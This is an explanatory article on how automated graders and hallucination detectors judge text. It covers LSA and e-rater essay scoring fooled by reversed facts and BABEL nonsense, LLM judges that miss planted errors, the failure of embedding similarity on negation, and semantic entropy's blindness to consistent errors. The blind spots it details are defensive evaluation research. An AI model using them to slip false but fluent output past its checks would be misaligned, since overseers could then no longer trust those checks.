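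The first was a biology essay that traced the path of blood through the heart and lungs. On a scale of 1 to 5, it had scored 4 overall, with 4 for content and 3 each for style and mechanics. McGee reversed the order of its thirteen sentences without changing the sentences themselves, so that the essay began with the end of the cycle and ended with a definition of the heart. The score stayed the same. The part of the score that comes from latent semantic analysis could not have changed, because it depends on the sum of the words, which is the same in any order.

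For the second test, McGee used a 564-word history essay on the Great Depression and the New Deal, which had scored 5 overall and 5 for content. He reversed the claims in all 24 sentences. Where the original described many problems facing the nation in 1938, after the stock market crash of 1929, the new version described few problems in 1929, after a crash in 1938. It also changed Roosevelt from a moderate who tried to expand opportunity for independent businessmen to a radical who tried to diminish it. The altered essay again scored 5 overall, with the same marks for content, style and mechanics.

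This result is more informative than the first because the words had changed, so the score could have changed too. But many of the replacements were opposites, such as "smallest" for "biggest" and "after" for "before". Opposites tend to have similar positions, so the false essay presumably stayed close to the same good essays as the true one.

The third essay answered a question about aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. It explained which symptoms indicate damage to which part of the brain, and scored 7 on a 10-point scale. McGee kept most of the vocabulary but scrambled the grammar and made the diagnosis absurd. An inference of damage to Broca's area, a region involved in speech, became "alert Tom Broca that his communicate was damaged". The content score fell from 7 to 6, but the mechanics score rose from 6 to 7, and the overall score stayed at 7.

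McGee tested only three essays on a demonstration page and designed the changes to expose what the program ignored, so the results can't show how often it misjudged real students. The product's checks for nonsense may also not have been running on that page. Still, McGee got the same scores four years later, and the results are what we would expect from the method's structure. Miller gives the example of a student who confuses "left" and "right" throughout an essay on the heart's ventricles. A human grader might take off many marks, but latent semantic analysis would miss the mistake altogether.

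### Landauer's defence

Landauer acknowledged much of this. He wrote that the method captures how far two documents are about the same thing, but misses details, "sometimes important ones", of what they say about it. He said it was weak on single sentences, especially where negation matters, and fell well short of human graders on short answers. It could not handle mathematical answers. He argued that these weaknesses matter less in a long essay, for two reasons.

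One reason is that long passages repeat themselves. An essay on the heart mentions blood, valves and arteries many times, so the effects of grammar in any one sentence tend to average out. Landauer added that human readers also overlook a misplaced "not". The argument is reasonable for slips, since one slip is weak evidence of how much a student knows. It is much weaker for errors that all point the same way, like those in McGee's history essay, because the rest of the essay doesn't correct them.

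His other reason was an estimate of how much information word choice carries. He measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He assumed that an educated adult knows about 100,000 word forms and that a typical sentence has 20 words. Then:

word choice: log₂(100,000²⁰) = 20 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 332 bits

word order: log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits

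share carried by word choice: 332 / (332 + 61) = 332 / 393 ≈ 84%

The division is correct, but the estimate counts word order twice. The number of ways to fill 20 places is 100,000²⁰, which already includes every order of the same words. The whole sentence therefore has at most 332 bits. If the 20 words are all different, about 61 of those bits come from their order, which leaves 271 for word choice, or 82% of the total. The correction hardly changes Landauer's figure.

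The problem is that the percentage is based on how many strings of words are possible, most of them gibberish, and treats every difference between them as equally important. By the same method, a five-word reply has at most 83 bits (5 × 16.6). For the parent of a child with flu, the difference that matters most is between "Give her paracetamol, not aspirin" and "Give her aspirin, not paracetamol", but choosing between them takes only one bit, or about 1% of the total.

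The same is true of adding a "not" to a sentence. Even if "not" counts as a full choice from 100,000 words, it accounts for at most 16.6 of the 332 bits, or 5%, and it can make a true sentence false. Latent semantic analysis can register that the word is present, but not which statement it negates. A program could therefore keep well over 90% of a text's information, measured this way, and still lose what determines whether the text is true.

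### The good-faith condition

The most likely reason the method agrees with human graders, despite missing so much, is that vocabulary and knowledge go together among students who are honestly trying to answer the question. A student who has learned how blood moves through the heart has usually picked up words such as "ventricle" and "pulmonary", while one who hasn't done the reading tends to lack both the words and the facts. A program that measures only the words will therefore rank these students roughly correctly.

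McGee reports that representatives of ETS, which makes scoring software, admitted that people could write essays to trick their program into giving top scores. But they held that a fair test should use the kind of essay a real student would submit, which they called a "good faith effort". By that standard, McGee's altered essays prove little, since no student who knew enough to write the original would reverse every fact in it.

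The condition is sensible for predicting how a program will do on an ordinary class, but harder to defend once students know what the program measures. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares the situation to a house with a library. Full bookshelves suggest that the owner is well read, but an interior decorator can also buy books by the foot.

Some evidence suggests that real students respond this way. Miller describes State the Essence, a program that used latent semantic analysis to help schoolchildren write summaries and showed them a score for content. Many children gave up on good style and raised their scores in the easiest way they could find, and human graders then marked them down heavily for organisation and mechanics. Although the children weren't trying to defraud anyone, seeing the score was enough to weaken the link between what the program measured and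 what their teachers wanted.

Something similar may have happened in high-stakes exams. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China over half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested, as one possible explanation, that some candidates had memorised long passages at coaching schools. A human rater might recognise such a passage as slightly off the subject, while e-rater would reward its good grammar and structure. Perelman thinks e-rater's failure to catch many errors with articles ("a" and "the") may also have contributed.

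The makers of the Intelligent Essay Assessor were cautious about where to use it. Johnson quotes a vice president of the company who distinguished college admissions tests from the tests that prepare students for them. The testing company Pearson licensed the software for preparatory exams, while people continued to grade the high-stakes essays.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

ETS tested e-rater without the good-faith condition. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues explained to writing experts and others how e-rater worked, then invited them to write essays that would get higher or lower scores than they deserved. Two trained readers also scored each essay.

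The 27 writers produced 63 essays. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 that they expected it to overrate, but underrated only 10 of the 24 well-written essays that they expected it to underrate. Powers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the two human readers, but e-rater's correlations with them were only 0.42 and 0.37, far below its usual agreement with people. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked best for inflating a score. Essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic were also overrated if they contained relevant words and complex sentences.

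ETS responded by adding checks for particular tricks. According to Powers and colleagues (2014), later versions flagged this kind of repetition and sent those essays straight to human raters. But a check for repetition doesn't catch an essay that is varied and meaningless. In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, to write such essays. It turned one to three keywords into pages of grammatical-looking nonsense with long, rare words, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

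Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to an ETS practice website that used e-rater. None scored below 4 on the 6-point scale, and 16 got the top score of 6. Length seems to have helped, since 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman could not try the essays on the Intelligent Essay Assessor because Pearson, which had bought its maker, refused him access.

A later ETS study, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. The researchers generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. They then trained a classifier on e-rater's own measurements to separate BABEL essays from students' essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. Of another 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, nearly all of which human raters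 had given the lowest score or judged impossible to score.

The classifier is a good example of placement working without understanding, because BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its essays lay in a region of their own. But the result is limited to essays with unusual vocabulary. McGee's false history essay used ordinary words in ordinary sentences, so it contained nothing that a detector of strange vocabulary would flag.

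Perelman objected that the detector addressed a problem that didn't exist, because no student could run BABEL in an exam room. Students could still pad their essays and memorise rare words. Cahill and colleagues conceded part of this, noting that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text might be harder to identify. They also pointed out that, in high-stakes exams, human raters rescore any essay where e-rater and a human differ widely, a safeguard that works because a person has read the essay.

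### Essay scoring in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved from word counts and hand-made measures to language models that process each word in context. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, say this change has substantially improved accuracy and agreement with human graders. But when they tested a scorer built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, they could easily inflate its scores by duplicating text, much the same trick that had worked on e-rater in 2001.

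Another approach is to give a general-purpose language model the question, the answer and a marking guide, and ask it for a grade. Such a model can respond to word order, whereas latent semantic analysis would give a scrambled answer the same score as the original. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition whose organisers scrambled the words of answers or swapped in unrelated material. The average rating from Google's Gemma 3 model fell from 82.9 to 32.9.

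The models were less consistent when the organisers kept the answer but replaced or scrambled the question. The average rating from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano fell from 65.5 to 26.4, but the average from Mistral 7B, an older and smaller model, fell only from 62.5 to 57.7. Mistral 7B apparently still gave credit for answers that looked good in themselves, whether or not they answered the question. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model did well at sorting answers into right and wrong, but on a five-way scale it labelled a significant portion of the irrelevant answers "partially correct".

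Correlation with human graders is still an incomplete test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models as essay graders and found that two models with equally good correlations could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A correlation depends on how a grader ranks essays, so it can stay high even if the grader is much too generous. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them steadier but no more accurate. Adjusting the scores against 30 to 100 essays that people had marked did make them more accurate. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that automated scoring of pupils' short answers has not improved as dramatically as language models have on other tests.

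*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (November 2026) reports the nearest recent equivalent to McGee's history test. The experiment used seven copies of one finished project, each with a different planted error. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, graded every copy three times. The original averaged 95%. The only error that lowered the average substantially was a script that generated random numbers and presented them as US Geological Survey data. A copy whose headline misstated the project's main finding lost few marks.

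Automated graders can still give high marks to fluent work that contains an important falsehood, though the reason may have changed. Latent semantic analysis could not detect that McGee had reversed the order of the sentences, because it did not represent their order. A current language model receives the whole text and would very probably detect the error if an essay dated the Wall Street crash to 1938. In the planted-error experiment, the overall mark doesn't show whether a model missed the wrong headline or detected it and made only a small deduction for one error in a good project.

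Asking narrower questions may help. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that when a model scores several qualities of an essay at once, the scores partly reflect a shared general impression. Scoring each quality separately halved this effect in an exploratory test. Someone who needs to know whether a report's main finding is right should ask the model about that finding directly, because a report can score 95% even if its main finding is wrong.

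## Checking answers by their similarity to a source

Essay-marking software compared a student's essay with other essays. A similar check compares a chatbot's answer with the documents it drew on. Many chatbots now search a collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's manuals, before they reply. A search program finds passages related to the user's question, often by comparing embeddings, and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

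A model given the right passage can still hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. But an overseer can now check the answer against that passage, and the check that takes the least computation reuses the embeddings. An answer that draws on a passage should be about the same things in similar words, so its embedding should lie close to the passage's. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list embedding comparison as one of five main ways to detect hallucinations. They call it robust but warn that it can perform worse in unfamiliar subject areas. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested it and judged it much more harshly.

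### Faithful and correct

Suppose the source is an advice page that recommends paracetamol or ibuprofen for a child's fever and warns against aspirin. The answer "Give her aspirin" contradicts the page. The answer "Give her paracetamol, which supermarkets sell" adds a true claim that isn't on the page. Alansari and Luqman call it an intrinsic hallucination when an answer contradicts its source, and an extrinsic hallucination when it adds something the source doesn't support.

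Whether the supermarket answer counts as a hallucination depends on the standard. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two usual standards as rules about the claims c in an answer and a reference text R:

unfaithful: R does not support some claim c

factually wrong: R contradicts some claim c, or some specific, checkable claim c is false

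The supermarket answer is unfaithful but not factually wrong. An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong, if it repeats a mistake in the source. Comparing an answer with its source can at best detect unfaithfulness, which is usually enough for a hospital that trusts its own guidelines.

### Sinha's three scores

Sinha gave each answer three scores, with higher values meaning that a hallucination is more likely. One is based on cosine similarity:

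embedding score = 1 − (highest cosine between the answer and any retrieved document)

Another uses an entailment model, a program that estimates the probability that one text guarantees the truth of another. For each sentence of the answer, it takes the document that supports the sentence best. The least supported sentence then determines the score:

entailment score = 1 − (support for the least supported sentence)

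If the documents support one sentence with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The remaining score is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents. Sinha averaged the three scores with equal weights.

### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

Sinha turned the average into a detector using conformal prediction, a statistical technique for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. The program scores a set of known hallucinations and sets the threshold so that only a small share α of their scores fall below it.

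With 19 known hallucinations and α = 5%, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. A twentieth hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores below all the others, and so escapes, is 1 in 20. The detector's coverage is therefore 95%, whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed. For n known hallucinations:

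threshold = the k-th lowest score, where k = (n + 1) × α

When k isn't a whole number, the guarantee requires rounding down. Sinha's formula rounds up, but with 600 examples this lowers coverage by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The guarantee holds only if new hallucinations resemble the ones used for calibration. It also covers only hallucinations, so it doesn't limit how many good answers the detector flags. Sinha acknowledges that a detector that flags every answer meets any coverage target. The false positive rate therefore shows whether the score is useful.

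### Results at a 95% target

Sinha calibrated the detector on four collections of answers, aiming to catch 95% of the hallucinations in each.

| Collection | Source of the hallucinations | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | False answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Answers by six language models | 94.5% | 88% |
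| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

On Natural Questions, faithful answers had an average score of 0.110 and swapped answers 0.493, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. Sinha says the swapped answers came from the same topic area as the right ones but also calls them semantically distant from the source, and the scores suggest they were distant. An answer to a different question tends to mention different things, so a detector can find it by position alone. This is still useful because a search program sometimes retrieves the wrong document.

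On HaluEval, the average scores were 0.302 for faithful answers and 0.332 for hallucinated ones. To catch 95% of the hallucinations, the threshold had to drop to 0.060, and every faithful answer scored above that, so the detector flagged them all. A detector using a larger OpenAI embedding model also flagged every faithful answer. When Sinha lowered the target to catching 80% of hallucinations, the original detector still flagged 90% of the faithful answers.

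Sinha also gave a language model each HaluEval document and answer, and asked it to reply "faithful" or "hallucination". The model wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers. Sinha concluded that reasoning can solve the task, and that hallucinations by modern chatbots create a "semantic illusion" by staying so close to the source in subject and style that embeddings cannot reveal the error.

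### The judge missed a third of the hallucinations

Comparing 7% with 100% is misleading because the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, while the embedding detector caught about 95%. Sinha also compared the two at the same detection rate, and estimated that the embedding detector would still wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers if it caught 67% of hallucinations, far more than the judge's 7%.

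If 100 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the judge would flag 67 of them at these rates, along with 63 faithful answers, so about half its flags would be correct. The embedding detector would also flag 67 hallucinations, but along with 702 faithful answers. Fewer than 9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 10% if it picked answers at random.

The abstract calls the judge GPT-4, but the appendix shows that it was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. One passage in the appendix also gives the judge's false positive rate as 11% rather than 7%. The test used only 200 answers, and the confidence interval of 3.4% to 13.7% includes both figures.

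The judge received the document and the answer but not the question. It could therefore pass an answer that repeats the document accurately but answers a different question, such as one that names the wrong person mentioned in the document. This may explain some of the hallucinations it missed.

### What HaluEval measures

The embedding detector's worse-than-random result is also evidence against the claim that embeddings can't be used to distinguish HaluEval's hallucinated answers from its faithful ones. If embeddings carried no information about the difference, a detector that flags 67% of the hallucinations would flag about 67% of the faithful answers too. This one flagged 78% of them, so over this range of scores, faithful answers tended to lie farther from the source than hallucinated ones, the opposite of what the method requires.

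Length is a likely reason. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that HaluEval's correct answers are on average 11.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its false ones. A rule that always picks the shortest answer scores 95.9%. A full sentence can repeat more of a long passage's wording than a bare name can. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, in HaluEval and in other data.

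People wrote HaluEval's correct answers and a model wrote the false ones, so the two also differ in style. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, a classifier that only counts the words in the answers separates the false answers from the correct ones with an AUC of 0.966. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached 0.98 with a simple comparison of the wording of the false and reference answers.

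The judge's success on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned about facts. GPT-4o-mini had no examples to teach it the difference in style, but it may still accept a short phrase copied from a document more readily than a full sentence.

### Claims that go beyond the data

Sinha uses WikiBio to argue that older models make cruder errors, which embeddings can partly detect, and that detection will become harder as models improve. In the paper's averages, hallucinations score higher than faithful texts on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302). Sinha calls the WikiBio result "opposite to HaluEval", but only the size of the gap differs. The larger gap on WikiBio might reflect GPT-3's cruder errors, but it might also reflect the different tasks in the two collections.

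About 92% of WikiBio's 238 biographies contain hallucinations. Only about 19 are faithful, so a false positive rate measured on them is very uncertain. Flagging every biography would be about as accurate as the detector, which scored 91.6%.

RAGTruth is better evidence because people labelled answers that several models produced in ordinary use. Its 88% is based on only 65 faithful answers, but the low end of the confidence interval is still 77%. The rate was similar for OpenAI's models (89%) and the older, openly available Llama-2 models (86%), which gives little support to the idea that better models' answers are harder to check.

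The conclusion that all "semantic" methods fail is also too broad, because Sinha includes entailment models among them. An entailment model checks whether the source guarantees a claim, so it is much closer to a judge than to a subject classifier. The single entailment model in the detector did fail on HaluEval, with a false positive rate of 100%. But a calibrated pair of entailment models caught 93% of the hallucinations with a false positive rate of 57%. That false positive rate is too high for most uses, but it is the best in the study for any method that caught close to the target of 95%. Sinha never set that target for the judge.

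### Where similarity did better

There seems to be no direct replication of the study, but Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) got better results from cosine similarity in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations and had a language model rewrite the second sentence, either changing the wording slightly or clearly changing the meaning. A detector compared each rewritten pair with the closest pair in the regulations, and could leave about half the cases undecided. Among the cases it decided, it wrongly flagged 6 of 10,606 faithful rewrites but missed 1,185 of the 4,751 that changed the meaning.

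The conditions favoured the similarity check because the faithful rewrites were nearly copies of the source and some of the altered ones were absurd. One altered rule about fees included the phrase "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances". A chatbot's faithful answer usually summarises its source more freely, and its errors are usually less obvious.

A more realistic test used answers that a small model wrote without seeing the regulations. Cosine similarity reached an F1 (which combines the share of bad answers caught with the share of flags that were correct) of about 86%, again with half the answers undecided. But 714 of the 829 answers were unsupported or contradicted by the regulations, so flagging all 829 would give an F1 of about 93%. That makes 86% a poor result, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because setting aside the undecided answers may have changed the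 proportion of bad ones.

### Judges in 2026

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol caught 94.1% of the hallucinations but also wrongly flagged 28.8% of the other answers. Sinha's detector caught almost the same share of hallucinations on a different sample of RAGTruth, but wrongly flagged 88% of the other answers. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison at such high detection rates, and the judge did clearly better.

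Liu and colleagues also tested decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. One of these, pplx, caught 68.5% of the hallucinations with a false positive rate of 3.2%. The average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of good answers accepted is almost the same for pplx and GPT-6 Sol, about 82.7%. But a hospital that wants to miss as few hallucinations as possible might choose GPT-6 Sol, while a shop that doesn't want to block good answers might prefer pplx.

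A judge's confidence is of limited use for spotting its mistakes. Across five types of hallucination, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of all its verdicts and in 69% of its wrong ones.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. When asked to check faithfulness to a short reference answer, the judges tended to flag correct answers that only added information. Asking them to check factual correctness instead improved most judges' agreement with the human labels. An operator therefore has to decide which standard matters before comparing judges' error rates.

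### Contradictions that lie closer than paraphrases

Negation shows most clearly why similarity to a source is a poor test of faithfulness. Kersting and colleagues took a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. A detector that accepted only the closer sentence would accept the contradiction and reject the harmless rewording.

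Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give a shorter example in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. With MPNet, a widely used embedding model, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real." The contradiction replaces "real" with a word of opposite meaning instead of adding "not", as did many of the changes in McGee's inverted history essay.

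These are single examples, but Cao's larger collection shows the same problem with looser rewordings. Human raters had scored some pairs of sentences as roughly equivalent, with differences in detail. For these pairs, the embedding models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases, so negating a sentence moved its embedding about as far as loosely rewording it.

Human similarity ratings partly explain this. Sentences that share a topic get some credit on the rating scale even if they aren't equivalent, so a model that places "The horse is white" near "The horse is not white" is largely following the scale.

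### Repairing the comparison

The failure could occur because the embedding doesn't record the negation, or because it does but cosine similarity gives it too little weight. Cao's method reweights embeddings without changing the embedding model, so it can test which explanation is right.

The method starts with sentences that each have a paraphrase and a negation. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension (each number in the embedding), so the method can calculate how much each dimension helps to place the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation. If v_k is the average contribution of dimension k, the weight of that dimension is proportional to e^(a × v_k), where a controls how strongly the weights favour helpful dimensions.

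An invented example has three dimensions, and the last one records whether the sentence is negated:

original = (2, 2, 1), negation = (2, 2, −1), paraphrase = (2, −1, 2)

cos(original, negation) = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

cos(original, paraphrase) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

Doubling the last number in every embedding reverses the order:

cos(original, negation) = 4/12 ≈ 0.33

cos(original, paraphrase) = 10/(√12 × √21) ≈ 0.63

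Cao tried this on a harder test that mixes negations with opposites and involves picking the correct paraphrase from three candidates. Eight embedding models averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. Weights learned from only 200 examples raised the average to 74%. At least some of the information was already in the vectors, but ordinary cosine similarity didn't capture all of it.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, reached a similar conclusion about CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space. CLIP is good at detecting whether a photo contains a given object. But for captions such as "no dog", photos without the object scored higher than photos with it only 11% of the time. Models that other researchers had retrained to handle negation reached at most 19%.

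To find out why, they split each caption's vector into a part that matches the named objects and a remainder that contains the effect of words such as "no". A photo's score is the sum of the two parts' contributions. Suppose that for "no dog", a photo with a dog gets 0.30 from the object part and −0.01 from the remainder, while a photo without one gets 0.20 and 0.01. The dog photo scores higher, 0.29 to 0.21, even though the remainder favors the photo without a dog. Multiplying the remainder by 10 would reverse the order, giving the dog photo 0.20 and the other 0.30. In their experiments, amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on simple negation from 12% to about 66%.

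Handling the negation outside the score worked even better. This method used CLIP only to estimate the probability p that an object, such as a dog, was present, and then scored "no dog" as 1 − p. It ranked photos without the object above photos with it 89% of the time.

Captions of the form "neither A nor B" were an exception. For these, the remainder favoured photos that contained the objects, so the fault was in the vector itself and amplifying the remainder could not help. Most tests also covered only one or two objects at a time, and checking a photo for a dog is simpler than checking a guideline for a dosing rule.

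### Retraining the encoder

Another option is to retrain the model that produces the vectors. Truong and colleagues had a language model write negated versions of about 31,000 sentences, using words such as "not" and "never", prefixes such as "non-", and opposites (a plane that is "grounded" instead of flying). It also wrote cautious versions with words such as "probably". They then trained MPNet to place each sentence's vector closer to those of its cautious versions and farther from those of its negated ones.

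After retraining, the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine with the emphatic agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The retrained model was also tested on NevIR, a search test with pairs of queries that differ by a negation. A model passes an item only if it ranks two documents correctly for both queries, so guessing would pass 25% of items. The retrained model passed 40.6%, up from 8.1% for MPNet, which presumably scored below chance because it often preferred the same document for both queries.

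With the improvement, the average score on ordinary search tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and the score for grouping texts by subject fell from 43.7 to 36.9. Pushing a sentence away from its negation also pushes it away from other texts on the same subject, which search engines and subject classifiers need to find. Cao's reweighting avoids most of this conflict because an operator can apply the weights only to the tasks that need them.

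A model that read the query and documents together did better than either version of MPNet. Truong and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, the query and both documents and asked which document was more relevant, and it passed 74% of the NevIR items. It needed no training on negation, though it is far larger than MPNet and takes more compute to run.

### The vector or the measure

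When a similarity check misses a simple negation, the evidence suggests that the problem is mainly the similarity measure, because the vectors usually contain some trace of the "not" that a different comparison can use. This is less clear for "neither A nor B". Reweighting the comparison for negation wouldn't necessarily help with a wrong dose or date, which may leave an even fainter trace in the vector.

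Another problem, which better handling of negation would not solve, is that support runs in one direction. A guideline that warns against aspirin for anyone under 16 supports the answer "Don't give aspirin to an eight-year-old", but the answer doesn't support the whole guideline. When one encoder produces both vectors, their cosine is the same whichever text comes first, so a cosine threshold can't represent this relation exactly. The embedding of a long guideline also summarises dozens of statements, so the embedding of a short answer may be some distance from it even if the answer repeats one of those statements perfectly.

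Vectors may still be useful for the task. A classifier trained on both vectors could treat the source and the answer differently, and splitting documents into sentences would reduce the problem of length. But both changes move the method away from measuring closeness and towards testing whether one text supports another, which entailment models and language-model judges already do.

The remaining argument for similarity is that it takes little compute. Sinha suggests using embeddings as a first filter and sending only the flagged answers to a language model. On HaluEval, the filter at its 80% setting would send on 81% of the hallucinations and 90% of the faithful answers. With equal numbers of each, the language model would check about 15% fewer answers, but it would miss the 19% of hallucinations that the filter didn't flag.

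A cheap judge model is a better filter than similarity. Liu and colleagues spent about $11 checking 2,675 RAGTruth answers with GPT-6 Sol and 9 cents checking them with pplx. When the answers pplx judged with least confidence went to another decision model, the pair had slightly higher balanced accuracy than GPT-6 Sol (84.6% against 82.7%) at a few per cent of its cost. With pplx this cheap, few operators would need to rely on similarity to save money, though they would still need it to find the right passage.

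## Comparing a model's answers with one another

Many questions put to a chatbot come with no source document to check the answer against, but an overseer can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with a request to answer only if it knew. It replied "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, and because they differed, even a reader who had never heard of Kalai could tell that at least two were wrong.

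A language model's answers to the same question vary because the model usually chooses each token partly at random, using probabilities it computes. It gives one answer almost every time if that answer has nearly all the probability, but different answers if the probability is spread over many.

### Entropy over meanings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turned this into a score called semantic entropy. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

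Without the grouping, differences in wording would look like uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers gives 0.33.

To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, the program tests whether each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the reverse also holds. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Then:

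semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(C) is the probability that an answer falls in group C. The standard version calculates P(C) from the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) also reports a version that uses the share of sampled answers in each group. This version needs only the text of the answers and worked about as well.

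Suppose a parent asks a chatbot ten times from what age a child can take aspirin without a prescription. Five answers say 16, three say 12 and two say 18:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03

If all ten answers say 16, there is one group with a probability of 1:

−(1 × ln 1) = 0

Ten different answers would give the maximum for ten samples, ln 10, or about 2.30.

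Only one age can be right, so the correct answers can't outnumber the largest group. With a split of 5, 3 and 2, at least five of the ten answers are wrong, and a program can establish this without any facts about aspirin. When all ten agree, the same reasoning can't show that any are wrong. If all ten answers were 12, the entropy would also be 0.

This argument requires that answers in different groups cannot both be correct. If the parent had asked for a medicine that brings down a fever, five answers naming paracetamol and five naming ibuprofen would give an entropy of 0.69, although both are correct.

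### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. For each question, a model gave one answer with little randomness, which was marked right or wrong, and ten more with greater randomness, which were used to calculate the entropy. The researchers withheld the background passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

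The main measure was AUROC, another name for the AUC reported for classifiers on HaluEval. Here it is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, with ties counting as half.

For example, suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 1.03 and 0.33, and three right answers have 0, 0 and 0.69. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the model had repeated the second wrong answer every time, that answer's entropy would be 0. It would tie with two of the right answers and fall below the third, and the AUROC would drop to 4/6, or about 0.67.

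Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without the grouping scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687, and did worse on questions from a different collection than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy avoided this problem because it needed no examples of right and wrong answers.

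For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A program then computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method also detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

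### Errors that a model repeats

The 2024 paper states that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, classing an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing.

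Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores are close to inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for the agreement that semantic entropy measures. Their comparison of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters is more informative. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues in more capable models, asking a question repeatedly will miss a growing share of their errors.

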